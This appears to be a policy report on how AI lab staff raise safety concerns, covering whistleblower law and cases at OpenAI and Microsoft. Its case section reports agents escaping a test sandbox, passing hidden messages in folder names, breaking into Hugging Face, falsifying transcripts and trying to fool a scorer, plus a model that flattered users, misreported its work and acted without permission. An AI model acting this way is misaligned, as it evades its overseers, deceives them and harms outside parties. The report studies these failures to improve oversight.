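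Publication let outsiders find specific faults. AIWI had criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy for giving the legal team too much control, because company lawyers have a duty to protect the company. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) judged that the revised version wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, including three of the five most important. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations, so the campaign may deserve only part of the credit. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no regular figures and no clear evidence that the compliance team is independent of executives. It also doubted that staff could enforce OpenAI's promises in court where the law does not already protect them.

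For this reason, AIWI advises insiders with a serious concern to see a lawyer before they use any internal channel. It cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, in which about three quarters of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had the people in 95% of documented retaliation cases. The 95% figure is not the share of internal reporters who face retaliation. Companies can rarely punish someone they don't know about, and a concern that a manager quietly fixes never appears in the regulator's files. Still, the figures show that a written policy does not guarantee protection. After OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals, Koch, one of AIWI's two leaders, went further in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), arguing that it is dangerous to rely on the labs to regulate themselves.

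A published policy can reduce fear that comes from uncertainty, because staff can check what it covers without anyone at work knowing they looked. Publication also makes it harder for a company to withdraw a promise quietly. It does less to change unspoken beliefs, since people who assume they shouldn't go over their boss's head are unlikely to look for a document that would allow it.

### Review of research before publication

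Many AI lab staff are researchers, and the communication rule they know best is that the company must approve their work before they publish it. This review can catch errors and protect secrets, but disputes begin when researchers suspect reviewers of removing bad news.

In 2020, Google introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they worked on subjects such as recognising emotions or sorting people by race, gender or political views. Google explained that even projects that seemed harmless increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal problems. If a researcher drops an idea to avoid such a review, there is no draft to show colleagues what was held back, as there would be if reviewers had blocked a finished paper. The company's leaders also don't learn what the research would have taught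 them.

The best-known dispute at Google, in the same year, was over a finished paper. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team, had written with colleagues about the risks of large language models. According to AIWI, her manager approved the paper before executives blocked its publication. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, replied that the paper had ignored relevant research and that the authors had submitted it a day before their deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. About 7,000 people signed an open letter in protest, members of Congress made inquiries and Google reorganised its work on AI ethics.

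Even if Dean was right about the paper's faults, colleagues could conclude that an author who fights for a critical paper loses her job. Google might have made that conclusion less likely by giving authors a right of appeal and reviewers written standards, so that other researchers could check the decision against those standards.

The 2025 dispute at OpenAI was about its economic research. AIWI's list of anonymous disclosures includes a claim that OpenAI suppressed internal work on AI's negative economic effects while publishing research that an outside economist considered self-promotional. AIWI took its cases from public sources and did not ask the companies for comment. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had answered the complaint in a message to staff. He wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that because it also puts AI into the world, it has to build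 solutions as well as point out problems.

That is a defensible aim for a company. It also closely resembles the belief that people need solid data or a solution before they speak up. An economist who finds that AI is eliminating a type of job may have no remedy. If she thinks her leaders won't publish the finding without one, she may work on something else.

Limits on publication don't directly stop anyone from warning a manager, and staff at both companies could still share their findings internally. The limits mainly make raising concerns seem more futile, because a researcher who has seen careful work never get through review has less reason to expect an informal warning to achieve anything.

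OpenAI said in its 2026 survey answers that outside testers who examine a model before release need its approval to publish confidential details. One of these testers, METR, published its findings after such a review and stated that OpenAI's changes had not altered METR's conclusions. If a lab such as OpenAI let its own researchers add a similar statement to their papers, or decline to add one, colleagues could better judge whether the reviewers were protecting secrets or suppressing bad news.

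## What must labs allow by law?

AI labs must generally let staff report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but the law gives much weaker protection to warnings about dangers that break no law. California has protected some of these warnings since January 2026, although only those that certain staff raise about catastrophic risks. A federal bill would go further, but Congress has not passed it.

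### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws name a kind of wrongdoing, such as fraud or pollution, and protect people who report it. This gives judges a clear test, because they can compare what the employee reported with what the law forbids. This approach works badly for AI, which legislators have barely regulated.

No single whistleblower law in the United States covers everyone. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects only government employees when they warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Private-sector employees depend on a patchwork of federal and state laws, most of which protect only reports of specific violations.

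New York is an exception because its general labour law protects private-sector employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. The state's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, has no whistleblower provisions, so AI lab staff there rely on the older labour law.

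### What California's SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies as a covered employee, but a recruiter does not. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

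A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

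- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The employee may instead believe that the developer has violated SB 53's safety rules. These require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a large developer that breaks a promise in its framework now breaks the law. Sayidali and colleagues leave out this case when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

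Covered employees may take either kind of concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A lab may not retaliate against them for doing so or use any policy or contract to stop them. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, outside researchers or the public.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. These duties address the belief that reporting is futile as well as the fear of reporting, because an employee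 can see whether the company is acting on her report and knows that it will reach people above her manager.

Labs must tell covered employees about these rights, for example by posting notices in the workplace or by sending a written notice each year that employees acknowledge. These notices could make a vague confidentiality agreement less likely to deter employees from raising concerns. Each lab must also decide which employees it considers covered, and an employee who never receives a notice may conclude that the law does not protect her.

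In court, the employee has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to order a temporary remedy while the case continues must consider the chilling effect on colleagues. A lab that loses may have to pay the employee's legal fees. SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million apply to breaches of its publishing, reporting and framework rules, but not to retaliation.

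### The engineer's log under SB 53

The engineer might not be a covered employee, because she maintains the test environment but is not on the safety team. She could argue that the environment is a sandbox meant to contain agents, so maintaining it means managing the risk that one escapes. Her lab could reply that her job is to keep tests running, and the wording of the law fits both readings.

The danger test is harder for her to meet. An agent that escaped a sandbox on its own may have evaded its developer's control, but she would also need reasonable cause to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. One log with no evidence of harm does little to show that. Her case would be stronger if the log showed the agent probing a power station's control systems.

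Her best argument may be that the lab is about to break a promise in its published framework, because she can then report a violation of law without predicting a catastrophe. She would not have to be a "covered employee" under SB 53 either. An older section of California's labour code, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Checking the framework might therefore protect her better than another 2,000 hours of test runs.

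SB 53's protection would also depend on whom she told. It would protect her if she messaged her manager, but not if she messaged a friend at a university. If she messaged the colleagues who built the sandbox, it would protect her only if they were covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The law can lose much of its benefit if employees doubt that it covers them. Suppose her shares and visa again put the harm from a penalty (*C*) at 1,000, so that speaking has a downside of 22 and a benefit of 10. If she were sure that SB 53 covered her and that a court would restore most of what she lost, *C* might fall to 100 and the downside to 0.02 × 100 + 2 = 4, so she would speak. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it covers her, *C* averages 700 and the downside is 16, so she stays silent. She would need to be more than two-thirds sure of coverage before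 the law changed her decision. A lab could remove the doubt by promising every employee the same rights.

It is still unknown whether SB 53 deters retaliation. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish annual anonymised figures on the employee reports the office has reviewed. These figures won't include concerns that staff raised only inside the company.

### Protection in Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, trainees, job applicants, former staff and colleagues who help someone report. People who report need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they may go to an authority without telling their employer first. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge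 a report within seven days and normally respond in substance within three months.

The directive still covers only breaches of law, including potential ones. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a breach. If the engineer worked in Dublin, she could report that her lab was about to release a model without finding out why it had left its sandbox, even if she could not show that 50 people might die.

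The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office afterwards. An engineer in San Francisco could send her log through the tool, but European law would probably not protect her job.

European law also protects people who go public if an authority has failed to act on their report, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. This protection is close to what the "Right to Warn" signers asked of AI companies in their fourth principle.

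A 1998 British law, rather than the directive, covers Google DeepMind's staff in London. It protects workers who disclose a concern if they reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is in danger and that disclosure is in the public interest, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It also cancels any contract term, including a non-disparagement clause, that would prevent a protected disclosure. The conditions for protection are much stricter for telling a journalist than for telling an employer.

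### Securities and labour law

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule by imposing an agreement that would silence people, even if it never enforces it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports that the complaint about OpenAI's agreements alleged, among other things, that staff needed approval before making disclosures to federal authorities.

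The rule removes a penalty before anyone has to risk it, which is what a frightened employee needs. But it covers only securities matters, so the engineer could not use it just because an agent had left its sandbox. She could use it if her lab had told investors that its agents never do this, since that might be fraud.

American labour law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even without a union, but it excludes supervisors. It gives much less protection to employees who criticise their employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute over working conditions. If the engineer and her colleagues complained that a release date forced them to work nights and skip checks, they would have a reasonable claim to protection. A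 joint public statement that the model was unsafe would probably not be protected.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three other Republicans and three Democrats. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the row over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that the bill was needed. It would protect people who report an AI-related violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

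The engineer would be better off under this bill than under SB 53. It covers current employees in any job, former employees and independent contractors, and its test for danger sets no minimum number of deaths. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) lists the people she could tell: a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress. If her lab retaliated, she could win back her job and receive double her lost pay with interest. The lab could not use a confidentiality agreement against her for the disclosure or force her into private arbitration.

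The bill protects a warning about a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it, and it does not define an appropriate response. This condition could remove much of the bill's protection. Gitau and colleagues point out that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that an employer could cite even a cosmetic measure in its defence. The engineer's lab could produce the committee paper that reads "sandbox network fault, now fixed". She would then have to show that the repair was inadequate, although her concern is that nobody has checked.

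Sayidali, Ganz and Koch identify three other gaps, listed first in the table. The rest come from Gitau and colleagues, a group that includes all three of them.

| Gap | Who could lose out | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| The bill helps only after someone has spoken | A researcher whose agreement scares her out of calling a regulator | Make it illegal to impose such an agreement, as the SEC does |
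| It covers only people whom the lab pays | An unpaid outside tester who finds that a lab hid bad results | Cover anyone with access under a written agreement |
| It does not mention company shares | An employee whose lab cancels her shares | Name the loss of shares as a form of retaliation |
| It does not mention immigration status | An engineer whose lab threatens to end her visa sponsorship | Ban retaliation through visas |
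| It covers violations of federal law only | An employee who reports a breach of SB 53 | Add state laws on AI |
| It does not protect going public | Someone whose warning to a regulator goes unanswered | Protect public disclosure when other routes fail or the danger is imminent |

The gap in legal protection before anyone speaks matters most to whether staff stay silent, because a right to defend oneself in court is of little use to someone who never raises a concern. Sayidali and colleagues cite a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements deter reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

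Protecting public disclosure creates the risk that a mistaken employee will make dangerous details public, as does the fourth "Right to Warn" principle. The European conditions reduce this risk but do not remove it.

Gaps in legal coverage have defeated whistleblowers before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud against shareholders. Gitau and colleagues write that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

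The federal bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June 2026, lists no action after the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. That June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers were still working on that bill at the start of December, and it is uncertain whether the final text will include these protections.

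The prospects for a separate AI law looked poor in the autumn. Senator John Kennedy said that passing one would be impossible before the November elections and probably also in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

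### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no legal duties. Six companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation.

The accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls for four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers. None of the four bans retaliation or limits what a lab can put in a confidentiality agreement, so the accord does not protect staff who speak up.

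In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for those controls due by 31 January 2027. By then they also aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

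The accord could still make reporting seem less futile. An internal team that checks the controls might want to see the engineer's log, and a board committee that hears from an outside auditor would depend less on the chief executive's staff. But SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside auditors. The engineer could be taking a legal risk if she answered an auditor who asked whether she had seen anything unusual, unless her lab had told staff in writing that they may speak freely to auditors.

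## What has happened when lab staff reported a model's misbehaviour?

After staff warned about a model, one release was cancelled and another went ahead. In the best-documented cases, someone inside the company noticed the problem early. The warning usually failed later, because leaders trusted other evidence more or staff mistook the problem for an ordinary technical fault.

For each case, this section covers what staff saw, whom they told, what leaders did, and what changed in the rules. Most of the cases come from OpenAI, which has had several public failures and has published detailed accounts of two.

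### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what they call a "vibe check". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of these testers said the updated model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

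The other evidence favoured a launch. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users often prefer a model that agrees with them. That preference probably helped to make the model sycophantic, and it could also have made the user trial look like a success.

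OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The testers had spoken up, but OpenAI let the numbers overrule them. The software developer Simon Willison thought this was the biggest mistake (Willison (2025)). That is fair, but a lab can't cancel every launch because somebody finds the model odd. If a tester had attached three conversations in which the model praised a terrible plan, OpenAI would have had something to test.

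OpenAI then promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. It also promised to act on testers' impressions even when user trials looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce small updates along with their known faults.

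For staff, the promise about impressions matters most because it raises the chance that a hunch will change the outcome (*q* in the earlier formula). But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or how strongly, so its leaders can still decide that a hunch is too weak.

### An image generator that two companies shared

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested image generators in his spare time. In December 2023 he reported what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft used in Copilot Designer. He later found that Copilot Designer produced violent and sexualised pictures even when his prompts were innocent.

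Jones says he told Microsoft first, that Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, and that OpenAI did not reply. He published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model, but deleted it after his manager passed on a demand from Microsoft's lawyers. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general, and in March to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board.

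Both companies said the technique in his first report did not get past their safety systems. Microsoft also said it had suitable internal channels for such concerns. But within days of the March letters becoming public, it began blocking some of the requests that had produced the worst pictures. AIWI credits Jones's disclosures with safety updates to Copilot Designer, which stayed on the market. Microsoft announced no change to its rules on launches or staff reports.

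Jones was not on the product's team, and Microsoft, which sold the product, had not built the model. Microsoft and the model's developer could therefore each see his report as partly the other's responsibility. A lab that supplies models to other businesses could avoid this by naming one person to receive reports from its own staff and theirs. Whatever the lawyers intended, Jones's colleagues may also have learned from their demand that Microsoft would act faster against a public letter than against a faulty product.

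Being on the right team may not be enough to get a concern acted on either. AIWI's collection of anonymous cases includes press accounts from September 2025 in which more than 30 current and former xAI workers described the company's model, Grok, producing child sexual abuse material at users' request. According to AIWI, xAI's safety team had raised concerns about such material and the company had not acted on them. AIWI did not ask xAI for its side.

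### Warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and one another, but they could all reach an internal server that supplied software, and they used it to exchange messages and get online.

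The first signs appeared more than six weeks before the break-in. This timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The technical report describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
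| 4–6 July | The server crashed, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access | Took the server offline, repaired it and told its maker about the flaw |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
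| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI already knew that its agents were probably involved | Told the public |

The May sighting is the closest recorded case to a staff member finding a puzzling log. OpenAI's technical report does not record whom the team told. The team may have raised the matter without success or seen no reason to raise it.

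In June, the on-call staff worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board. In July, responders found a more serious problem and repaired the server, but the agents were still just as likely to look for a way out. The agents were online again by 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. They could no longer leave messages in files, so they wrote them in folder names (Fortune, 2026).

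Staff fixed a technical fault, but the leaders in charge of incident response missed what the fault revealed about the model, as could happen with the engineer's log. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone stayed silent out of fear, although a company reporting on its own failure might leave out fear even if it played a part. If the account is complete, a stronger ban on retaliation would have made little difference. Staff needed to know that agents secretly exchanging messages was a reason to stop the test, and who had the authority to stop it.

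Koch and two co-authors criticise OpenAI for disclosing the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. But OpenAI told the public within about a day of linking its agents to the breach, so the delay came mainly from failing to recognise what they had done. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, thought it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's own analysis. OpenAI's monitors raised the alert on 19 July, but it concerned activity inside OpenAI. Staff linked that activity to the breach when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of the same stolen credentials.

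OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and began writing new rules for incidents. The rules will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised communication between agents. They will cover what employees notice as well as what monitors flag, and specify who may pause a test. By early September, OpenAI also required a model to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends, before staff could use it.

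A list like this could counter the belief that people need solid data before they speak up. If the list included "an agent reached the internet without permission", the engineer could report her log without first deciding whether the agent had meant to escape. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning exactly what to look for.

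### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but invited them back when they needed more data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Agents had also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small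 falsified passages.

The investigators also differed from OpenAI on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's report says they tried to find or steal the test answers. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This difference could matter for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully would not address attempts to fool the scorer.

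METR could not investigate how OpenAI's staff responded. OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the May sighting, and the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who knew what, and when. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

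Outside investigators have their own reasons to be careful about what they say. METR took no payment, but it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It acknowledged that these concerns had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by its conclusions. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR's technical contact inside OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers dismissed in October.

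### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in an interview for the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools that might be unsafe.

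News reports differ on what prompted the decision. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes it to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers, while *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) attributes it to test results. Zeff's account fits both, because the researchers raised their concerns during internal testing. Jain's reasons mainly concerned the model's performance, including poor results on alignment tests.

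Routine tests therefore seem to have been decisive, with staff interpreting and passing on the results. No public account describes an employee who warned leaders before the tests or disagreed with the results. Someone may have done so without it becoming public, since a company has little reason to mention an informal warning once it can cite a test result.

A failed test is much easier to report than a hunch. An evaluator who reports one is doing her job, so she has less reason to fear being called a troublemaker. She also has the solid data that many employees think they need before speaking up. But tests can only catch problems that somebody thought to test for, and in April 2025 nobody had built a launch test for sycophancy.

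OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch may have helped, but the two decisions also differed in other ways. By September 2026, OpenAI was under heavy pressure over the Hugging Face incident, and Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI also expected its future models to be more capable, which would have made this one easier to give up. A lab under less pressure, or with no successor on the way, might have judged the same results more leniently.

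In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its rules that covers alignment tests before internal use and has a section on disclosing incidents. The company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### Two disputed dismissals

OpenAI dismissed two people who had raised concerns about security or a planned product, not about a model that had already misbehaved. Their cases still matter because colleagues may use them to judge what happens to people who object.

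In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a team that worked on controlling future AI systems. He gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies, and that the company formally warned him for sending it to some board members after a security incident. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking, which he said referred to a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had checked the document for sensitive material, and that the company told him it was dismissing him instead of warning him again because of the memo.

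OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of the company's security.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January 2026 on the grounds that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She had told colleagues that it could harm users and that the company could not reliably keep such content away from teenagers. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

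Outsiders cannot settle either dispute, because the evidence is in personnel files and private conversations. Aschenbrenner and the company agree that he shared a document outside it, but disagree about whether the document was confidential and whether sharing it was the real reason for his dismissal. Which document led to the dismissal could matter in court, because American law protects reports inside a company more than disclosures to private outsiders.

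Even if OpenAI's explanation is true, Aschenbrenner's dismissal may make colleagues warier of writing to the board. A lab could reduce this effect by having someone independent of management review the dismissal of any employee who recently raised a concern, and by telling staff that the review took place. OpenAI has not publicly linked any change in its rules to either dismissal.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

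People outside a lab mostly hear about warnings that failed, which creates a selection problem. If a manager reads an engineer's log, delays a test and fixes the problem, journalists may have nothing to report, but the log may become news if the manager ignores it and an agent then breaks into another company.

Even a complete list of public cases cannot show how well a lab handles concerns, because it leaves out the concerns that stayed private. Suppose staff at a hypothetical lab raise 1,000 concerns in a year and leaders mishandle 50 of them. If ten of those 50 become public, along with two of the 950 that leaders handled well, 83% of the public cases are failures, although the true failure rate is 5%. If leaders mishandled 500 concerns instead, and ten failures and two successes again became public, the public record would look the same even though the true rate was ten times as high.

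The successes that become public can also be unrepresentative. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, when a cautious decision was good publicity. If the company had quietly retrained the model before setting a release date, outsiders might never have known that the model had failed a test.

Collections of cases have the same weakness. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. In all six cases with a named whistleblower, the person first tried internal channels and the company later changed something. These cases can't show how often speaking up works, because people who went public and changed nothing are less likely to be well known. OpenAI accounts for six of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, which could reflect worse conduct, more press attention or staff who are more willing to talk to reporters.

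Individual cases are still good evidence of how a warning can fail. The GPT-4o update shows that a lab can overrule testers' concerns because its numbers are favourable. The Hugging Face incident shows that responders can repair a server without asking why the agents attacked it. A lab can check its own procedures for both weaknesses without knowing how common they are elsewhere.

To estimate a rate, labs would need to record cases before they know how each one will end. METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. To show how leaders treat warnings, the log would also have to record who first noticed each problem, whom they told and how long it took someone to act. It would have to include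 false alarms and problems that staff fixed quickly.

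## Are AI lab staff holding back safety concerns?

Some AI lab staff almost certainly hold back safety concerns, as employees do in most workplaces that researchers have studied, but nobody has published a reliable measure of how many. The most striking figure, 82%, comes from a poll with an unclear sample. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, which may have given their colleagues a reason for fear. Yet in the months before, many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had put their names to criticism of the race to build more powerful AI.

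### What surveys of AI workers have found

In October 2026, the marketing firm Movchan Agency published a poll of people who work in AI. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why they had stayed silent, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing shares.

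These answers fit the earlier guess that the possible harm from a penalty (*C*) is unusually large at AI labs. However, it is unclear how many people Movchan surveyed, how they were found, or whether any worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The term "AI worker" could cover both people who build frontier models and people who add chatbots to shop websites.

Recruitment could easily produce a figure this high. Suppose 500 of 1,000 workers have stayed silent in a meeting. If 30% of them answer a poll about silence but only 7% of the others do, the pollster gets 150 answers from silent workers and 35 from the rest, and reports that 81% have stayed silent. Recruitment could also make the figure too low, because the most frightened people may avoid any survey about their employer.

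The question's wording also makes the 82% hard to interpret. The figure would include an engineer who kept quiet about a sales demonstration they thought exaggerated a model's accuracy, as well as one who kept quiet after seeing an agent leave its sandbox. The first kind of concern may be common, since nearly a quarter of respondents told Movchan that their company overstated what its AI could do. The question also covers only meetings, so someone who said nothing in front of the team but later told the manager who needed to know would count as silent. And because it specifies professional risk, it leaves out people who said nothing because they thought speaking up would be futile.

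Even if the 82% figure is accurate, AI workers may not be unusual. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 85% of employees from ordinary industries said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them. The two questions differ, but both are about whether something has ever happened, and most people who have worked for a few years can remember one such occasion.

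AIWI has a better-designed survey, open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The questions cover barriers to speaking up, the channels employees would use and how their company evaluates concerns. Coventry University helped to develop the survey, and its ethics board approved it. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have released any results by early December 2026.

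AIWI has to check that its survey respondents work at a lab without learning who they are. It recruits through routes where it can partly confirm people's employer, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and removes contradictory responses. These precautions should make its sample much more relevant than a general poll of AI workers. However, AIWI promises on the survey page that it collects no metadata, then says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but the apparent contradiction might deter an engineer who is worried about her job from taking part.

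AIWI also lets respondents skip any question, including the one about their employer, and does not compare companies, so its results may show why lab staff stay silent but not at which labs. People who already distrust their lab may be the most likely to answer.

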